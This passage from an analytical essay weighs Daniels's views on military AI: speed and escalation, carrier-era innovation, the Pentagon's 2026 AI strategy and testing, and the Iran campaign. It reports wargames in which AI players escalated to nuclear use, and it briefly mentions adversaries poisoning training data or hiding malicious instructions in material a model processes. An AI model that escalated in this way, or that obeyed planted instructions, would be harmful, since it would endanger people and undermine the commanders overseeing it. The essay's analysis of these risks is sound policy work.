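The players also tried to show resolve by changing how independently their systems could act. The report suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A plausible reason is that putting its own people at risk makes a government's resolve more credible. However, the players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to an ally's security.

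Daniels slightly overstates what the game found. He attributes to it a general warning that widespread AI could cause inadvertent escalation and crisis instability, and says that machines in the game struggled to respond to de-escalatory signals. RAND's summary lists both points among the wider implications for deterrence, separately from the insights from the game, and RAND predicts only that machines will "likely" be worse than people at understanding signals. RAND also calls the report exploratory. The game shows one way speed could lead to escalation, but cannot show how often this would happen.

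Burgess Laird, who contributed to the report, explains the mechanism more fully in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government that fears defeat at machine speed has a reason to strike first. Once fighting starts, it may move too fast for leaders to exchange messages or look for a way to end it. If one side slows its attacks to signal restraint, machines programmed to exploit every opportunity may respond to the pause by advancing.

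Laird also imagines NATO drone swarms attacking Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command posts, so Moscow might think that NATO was targeting its nuclear weapons and use them while it still could. Laird points out that outpacing the decisions of a nuclear power is very different from outpacing those of a country like Iraq.

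Escalation in newer wargames may also come from the goals that people give AI players. Kenneth Payne found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. By contrast, League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after the researchers gave one side extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

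League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could describe any move, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu. League and Dawson therefore cannot say which difference mattered. But if goals are the main cause, slowing the machines down would remove only part of the danger.

### When people are too slow

Sometimes a slow decision is worthless. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound. If one travels 2 kilometres a second and radar detects it 200 kilometres away, the defenders have 100 seconds to intercept it, so an operator who needs two minutes will be too late, however good their judgment. Raska expects AI to handle such emergencies by following instructions that people have set in advance.

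Drone swarms create the same problem through numbers. If 100 drones will arrive in two minutes and an operator needs five seconds to deal with each, the operator can handle only 24. Scharre expects swarms to overwhelm human defenders and push militaries towards more autonomy, with people less and less able to supervise the machines.

This is the strongest case against Daniels, and he does not answer it in his 2021 essay, which discusses neither missile defence nor swarms. He does leave room for exceptions by asking militaries to specify which kind of AI they mean and what they want it to do. Intercepting a missile also resembles Boyd's original duel, with few inputs, a fairly constrained setting, and one side trying to react before the other's move succeeds.

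People can still exercise judgment in these cases, but they have to do it earlier. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* proposes that humans supervise the decision cycle instead of acting within it. The Army War College's War Room (2026) describes a model in which a system acts automatically once its confidence in a prediction passes a threshold a person has chosen.

Resetting the threshold means weighing the benefit of right decisions against the harm of wrong ones. If holding fire does no harm, the system should act only when its chance of being right exceeds *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm of a mistake divided by the benefit of a success. That threshold is 67 percent when *c* is 2 and 95 percent when *c* is 19. Holding fire against a real missile can be disastrous, which justifies a lower threshold. The calculation also works only if a system that reports 95 percent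 confidence is right 95 percent of the time.

Some systems, such as missile defences, must meet a deadline. Once they can meet it, further speed adds little, and accuracy still matters, as the Patriot shootings show. A staff choosing targets for the following week does not have the same need for speed.

### What has changed since 2021

Daniels returned to the subject in April 2024 with an article for Luftled. CSET's announcement, *Stuck between Real and Ideal* (2024), describes the article only as analysis of AI's military impact, so it does not show whether he had changed his mind about any of the 2021 arguments.

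Some of the technical claims in the 2021 essay are now out of date. Daniels thought AI's best near-term uses might be in support work such as maintenance, where representative data exist. Maven has since grown from an image-analysis tool into a decision-support platform that, according to Delaporte, all the major US combatant commands use. His doubts about image recognition were also too broad. *Military Artificial Intelligence in Norway*, published by nordics.info, gives recognising Russian military aircraft as an example of a narrow task that is easier for AI than for a person to do accurately. General-purpose language models have weakened his claim that each analysis tool needs massive amounts of specific data, because one model can now do many jobs.

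Other technical problems persist in new forms. Scharre notes that language models generate false information and may give analysts answers that match what they already believe. Adversaries can also poison the training data or hide malicious instructions in material that a model processes, so Daniels's warning about using AI where an adversary can deny or corrupt information still applies.

His conceptual objections depend much less on the state of the technology. Even with a perfect model, a commander would still face an enemy with different priorities and could still act too early. The objection about quality is the most vulnerable to progress in AI, because it becomes much weaker wherever AI is both faster and more accurate than people.

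Automation bias could get worse as AI improves, because operators who rarely see a mistake have less reason to check for one. The risk of escalation could also grow if both sides field faster systems. Daniels wrote in 2021 that approaching machine speed might be bad even if the technology worked perfectly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident involving one would be less likely to lead to a wider conflict.

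## How fast should the Pentagon adopt AI, and what must change first?

Daniels sets no timetable for adopting AI. He argues that it will change little about how the United States fights until the armed forces work out new ways to operate with it and reorganise accordingly. He also treats dependable testing as a sign that AI is ready to be used this way. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon shares his interest in new ways of fighting but appears to count testing among the obstacles to adoption.

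### The four elements of a military revolution

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in operations and organisation, often driven by technology, that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. Andrew Marshall adapted the idea from Soviet theorists of the 1980s. They feared that American sensors and precision weapons, together known as reconnaissance-strike, would cancel out the Soviet advantage in troop numbers in Europe. After the 1991 Gulf War, some people thought reconnaissance-strike was the only such revolution, but Marshall saw it as one in a series that included blitzkrieg and nuclear weapons.

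Daniels (2022), in *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”*, an article for Lawfare, divides a revolution into four elements. Aircraft carriers, his main historical example, show how they differ:

- Technological change: a new technology becomes available. In the 1920s and 1930s aircraft improved rapidly.
- Military systems evolution: armed forces build the technology into equipment. Navies built ships that could launch and recover aircraft.
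- Operational innovation: commanders find a new way to use the equipment. The US Navy had expected carriers to protect battleships, but came to use them to attack.
- Organisational adaptation: the force changes its structure. The Navy let aviators rise to command carriers and fleets, and later grouped several carriers into task forces.

Japan and the United States both had advanced carriers and aircraft. Daniels attributes the American advantage to the new operations and structures the Navy developed for them.

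### How the US Navy learned to use carriers

American strategists had identified Japan as their main Pacific rival as early as 1905. Daniels explains in *How revisiting naval aviation’s lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, his August 2023 op-ed for Breaking Defense, that this gave the Navy's experiments a specific enemy, ocean and problem. Officers tried out ideas in wargames at the Naval War College, tested them with real ships in exercises called Fleet Problems, and then studied how the carriers had performed. In Japan, Admiral Yamamoto changed his strategy on the eve of war partly because he had little confidence in the results of his navy's wargames.

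The Navy also needed someone to act on the results of its experiments. Admiral William Moffett led US naval aviation when others wanted a separate air force. He brought aviators into the Navy's officer corps so they could rise to senior commands, and he used the results to win over the Navy's leaders. Daniels says Japan's navy failed to develop officers with aviation experience and its leaders kept overrating the battleship.

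In *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, Jones (2026) gives the exercises less credit. The carrier Saratoga made a surprise mock strike on the Panama Canal in 1929, and Lexington made one on Pearl Harbor in 1932. But official reports focused on operational shortcomings, and in 1939 Admiral Ernest King still warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Navy had little except carriers to attack with. It lost two more of them around Guadalcanal in 1942, and it did not issue a common doctrine that let commanders mix and regroup carriers freely until mid-1943.

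Daniels accepts some of this, saying that Pearl Harbor arguably forced the Navy to embrace carriers and that luck played a part. But Jones's account weakens the lesson Daniels draws, because the peacetime Navy did not reorganise around carriers even after the exercises showed what they could do.

Daniels also overstates American carrier production. He writes that Japan produced seven carriers between 1942 and 1943 while the United States produced ninety. The commissioning dates in *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995* show that 51 joined the US Navy in those years, 35 of them escort carriers. Adding all 33 escort carriers that went to the Royal Navy would still give only 84. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-* counts 90 carriers in service at the end of 1944, so Daniels may have confused the size of the fleet with two years' output. Even 51 is about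 seven times his figure for Japan, but that gap reflects the size of American industry as well as the Navy's willingness to change.

### How AI compares

In 2022 Daniels found plenty of technological change in AI, some evolution of military systems, and almost no sign of the other two elements. Language processing, image recognition and decision support had advanced quickly, although models still failed in unfamiliar settings and enemies could fool them. The US military was starting to build AI into projects such as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services. But neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces because of AI.

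His prize paper, *The "AI RMA"*, concluded that in the near term AI was more likely to complete the reconnaissance-strike revolution than to start a new one. But in the Lawfare article he warned that analysts who dismiss even seemingly irrelevant uses of AI risk giving an advantage to a more creative enemy.

Daniels sees three differences between AI and aircraft carriers. The first is that AI can help with many tasks, such as navigation, image analysis and planning, whereas a carrier is one kind of ship belonging to one service. He therefore expects any near-term revolution to be confined to one field, such as cyber operations or autonomous vehicles.

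AI also has no obvious counterpart to Moffett. In 2023 Daniels pointed out that the CDAO sat at the policy level while the armed services would build most of the tools. An application that works for one service may fail for another, and sharing data and models between them takes unusual coordination. The Pentagon has since renamed the CDAO the "Super Intelligence Office" without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The renaming did not give the office a say over promotions, which were central to Moffett's success.

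Finally, private companies and universities develop most of the technology. The Pentagon can fund them, but its purchasing rules make it hard to keep up, and suppliers may set their own conditions, as Anthropic did.

### Testing as a sign of readiness

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, developers of software that identifies vehicles from a drone might argue that it rarely mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. They would then have to present their trial results, state which weather and terrain the trials covered, and explain what the operator should do when an identification is uncertain.

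In the Lawfare article, Daniels lists assurance cases and dependable test and evaluation among the later signs that AI may be about to disrupt warfare. They would suggest that the military needs to judge how AI performs at scale and has the means to do it. He does not say that every system must have an assurance case before it enters service, but a commander can hardly plan around a system without knowing how often it works.

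His warning about wargames and exercises reflects the same concern. He argues that if the organisers assume AI will perform consistently, the results will not reliably show what it can do in war.

Suppose the organisers of a wargame assume that AI-guided drones will find 18 of 20 enemy missile launchers, because the software did that well in the laboratory. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that the best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A 30 percent drop would leave the drones finding about 13 launchers, so about seven would survive instead of two. A plan to send ships into range after the first strike, which might be reasonable if two launchers were left, might then be disastrous.

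### The January strategy and the June memorandum

Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the Department of War (2026) tells its leaders to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a model to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, but in an official memorandum it could also mean agreement between offices.

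The strategy orders the CDAO to arrange deliveries so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. It also calls for eliminating "blockers", in a sentence that names test and evaluation alongside contracting and hiring. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing among the obstacles. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. In principle this could include much of the department's responsible AI policy, which Congress has not written into law.

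The strategy's approach to operational innovation is close to what Daniels recommends. Hegseth wants the armed forces to redesign their operational concepts as if today's AI had existed when they created them. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting. However, exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI may lose funding, which gives organisers a reason to include AI and make it look useful. This could encourage the unrealistic assumptions Daniels warned about. Whether it does depends largely on the criteria for "robust experimentation" that the CDAO must write under the strategy.

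NSPM-11, the June memorandum, has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from governance to speed. The memorandum emphasizes testing more than the January strategy does. The White House asked the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. It also wants a test range for national security AI, if money is available.

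### The case for haste

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this view. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although their strikes are still not very precise. A unit that needs ten drones to get through would have to launch 50 to 100 without the software and about 13 to 15 with it. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each, and units lose more drones, and perhaps lives, each month they go without them.

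Armed forces also learn by using equipment. American drones performed badly early in the war in Ukraine, and some companies improved theirs by testing them at the front. Waiting for a major war before adopting AI could be too late, because the United States would need not only drones but also new factories, supply chains, training and doctrine. The military is slow to make even simple changes. Steckler notes that the army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

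CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* also calls adoption at scale the critical next step. It criticises the decision to move the CDAO into the research and engineering organisation, arguing that the military would take the move as a sign that AI was not ready for everyday use.

These are good reasons to field useful tools quickly, but weaker reasons to cut testing. A drone navigation module does one job, and its users soon see whether the drones arrive, whereas a general-purpose model that recommends targets can make mistakes that nobody notices until after a strike, if at all.

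### Can testing keep up?

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) welcome the removal of old barriers as long overdue, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the workforce, policies and infrastructure to use AI widely. In May it increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects, and by mid-August had not explained their status.

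They argue that the old practice of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer works for generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so the numbers describe older models, but the wide range supports their point that a model needs testing on the task it will do. Rushed evaluation could also slow adoption, because operators bypass systems they do not trust.

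Kane and Chaudhry are too hard on NSPM-11. They say it requires new models to be deployed within a month, but the 30-day target comes from the January strategy, and the published memorandum says only "without delay". They also say it names no office responsible for assurance. This is true of assurance as a whole, but the memorandum does name the officials who must produce the testing methods.

Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight, not eliminate them, by investing in realistic test environments and in red-teaming, where specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testing is only one of eight barriers to adoption he lists, which also include technical limits, military culture, a weak industrial base and the difficulty of making new systems work with old ones. If he is right, waiving tests would save less time than the January strategy implies, because an untested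 drone would still need parts, trained crews and a doctrine for using it.

Kane and Chaudhry focus mainly on whether the Pentagon can evaluate the AI it deploys, and Steckler on what holds adoption back, while Daniels asks what the armed forces would do differently once they had the technology. The Pentagon could address all three concerns by testing systems in realistic exercises, since a single exercise can reveal both a fault in the software and a better way to use it.

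### Did AI revolutionise the 2026 Iran campaign?

Daniels's book, *AI and the Future of War*, argues that AI is not yet revolutionising warfare. This account relies on the publisher's description because no text, review or interview about the book is available. According to that description, Daniels says AI is helping militaries realise uses that technologists foresaw during the Cold War, but the difficulty of combining people with machines and coping with changing battlefields still prevents more fundamental change. He thinks this is not necessarily bad, because leaders still have time, though less and less, to develop safe and governable systems.

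The American air campaign against Iran in early 2026 is a hard test of this view. US Central Command used Maven, with Claude built into it, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

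An increase of that size might look like a revolution in itself. The think tank CNAS (2023) had already promoted a Foreign Affairs article asserting that AI "has sparked a security revolution". Technology and military systems, the first two of Daniels's elements, have advanced since 2022, when he called many of the best-known military AI programmes nascent.

The other two have changed much less. Finding targets with sensors and striking them from the air is still reconnaissance-strike, only faster, as the prize paper predicted. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven's reported capacity was almost 15 times that, which suggests that the supply of processed targets did not limit the campaign.

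Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success or change how America fights. Only the last of these findings bears directly on Daniels's claim, because an army can transform warfare and still lose, as Germany did after inventing blitzkrieg.

Daniels discussed AI's role in US military operations on Fox News on 22 March, during the Iran conflict. CSET's *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) mentions the interview but includes none of his remarks, so it does not show whether the conflict had changed his view.

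His claim would be easier to test if he said how much change counts as a revolution. Almost any faster way of finding and hitting targets could be described as completing the older revolution. It would be stronger evidence against him if commanders made a change like the Navy's in 1943, giving up an established way of fighting and rebuilding their units around AI. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette finds that the US military might need to change important aspects of how it operates to exploit AI's potential. Swarm Forge is meant to discover such changes, but it is one of the projects for which the Pentagon missed the July demonstration deadline.
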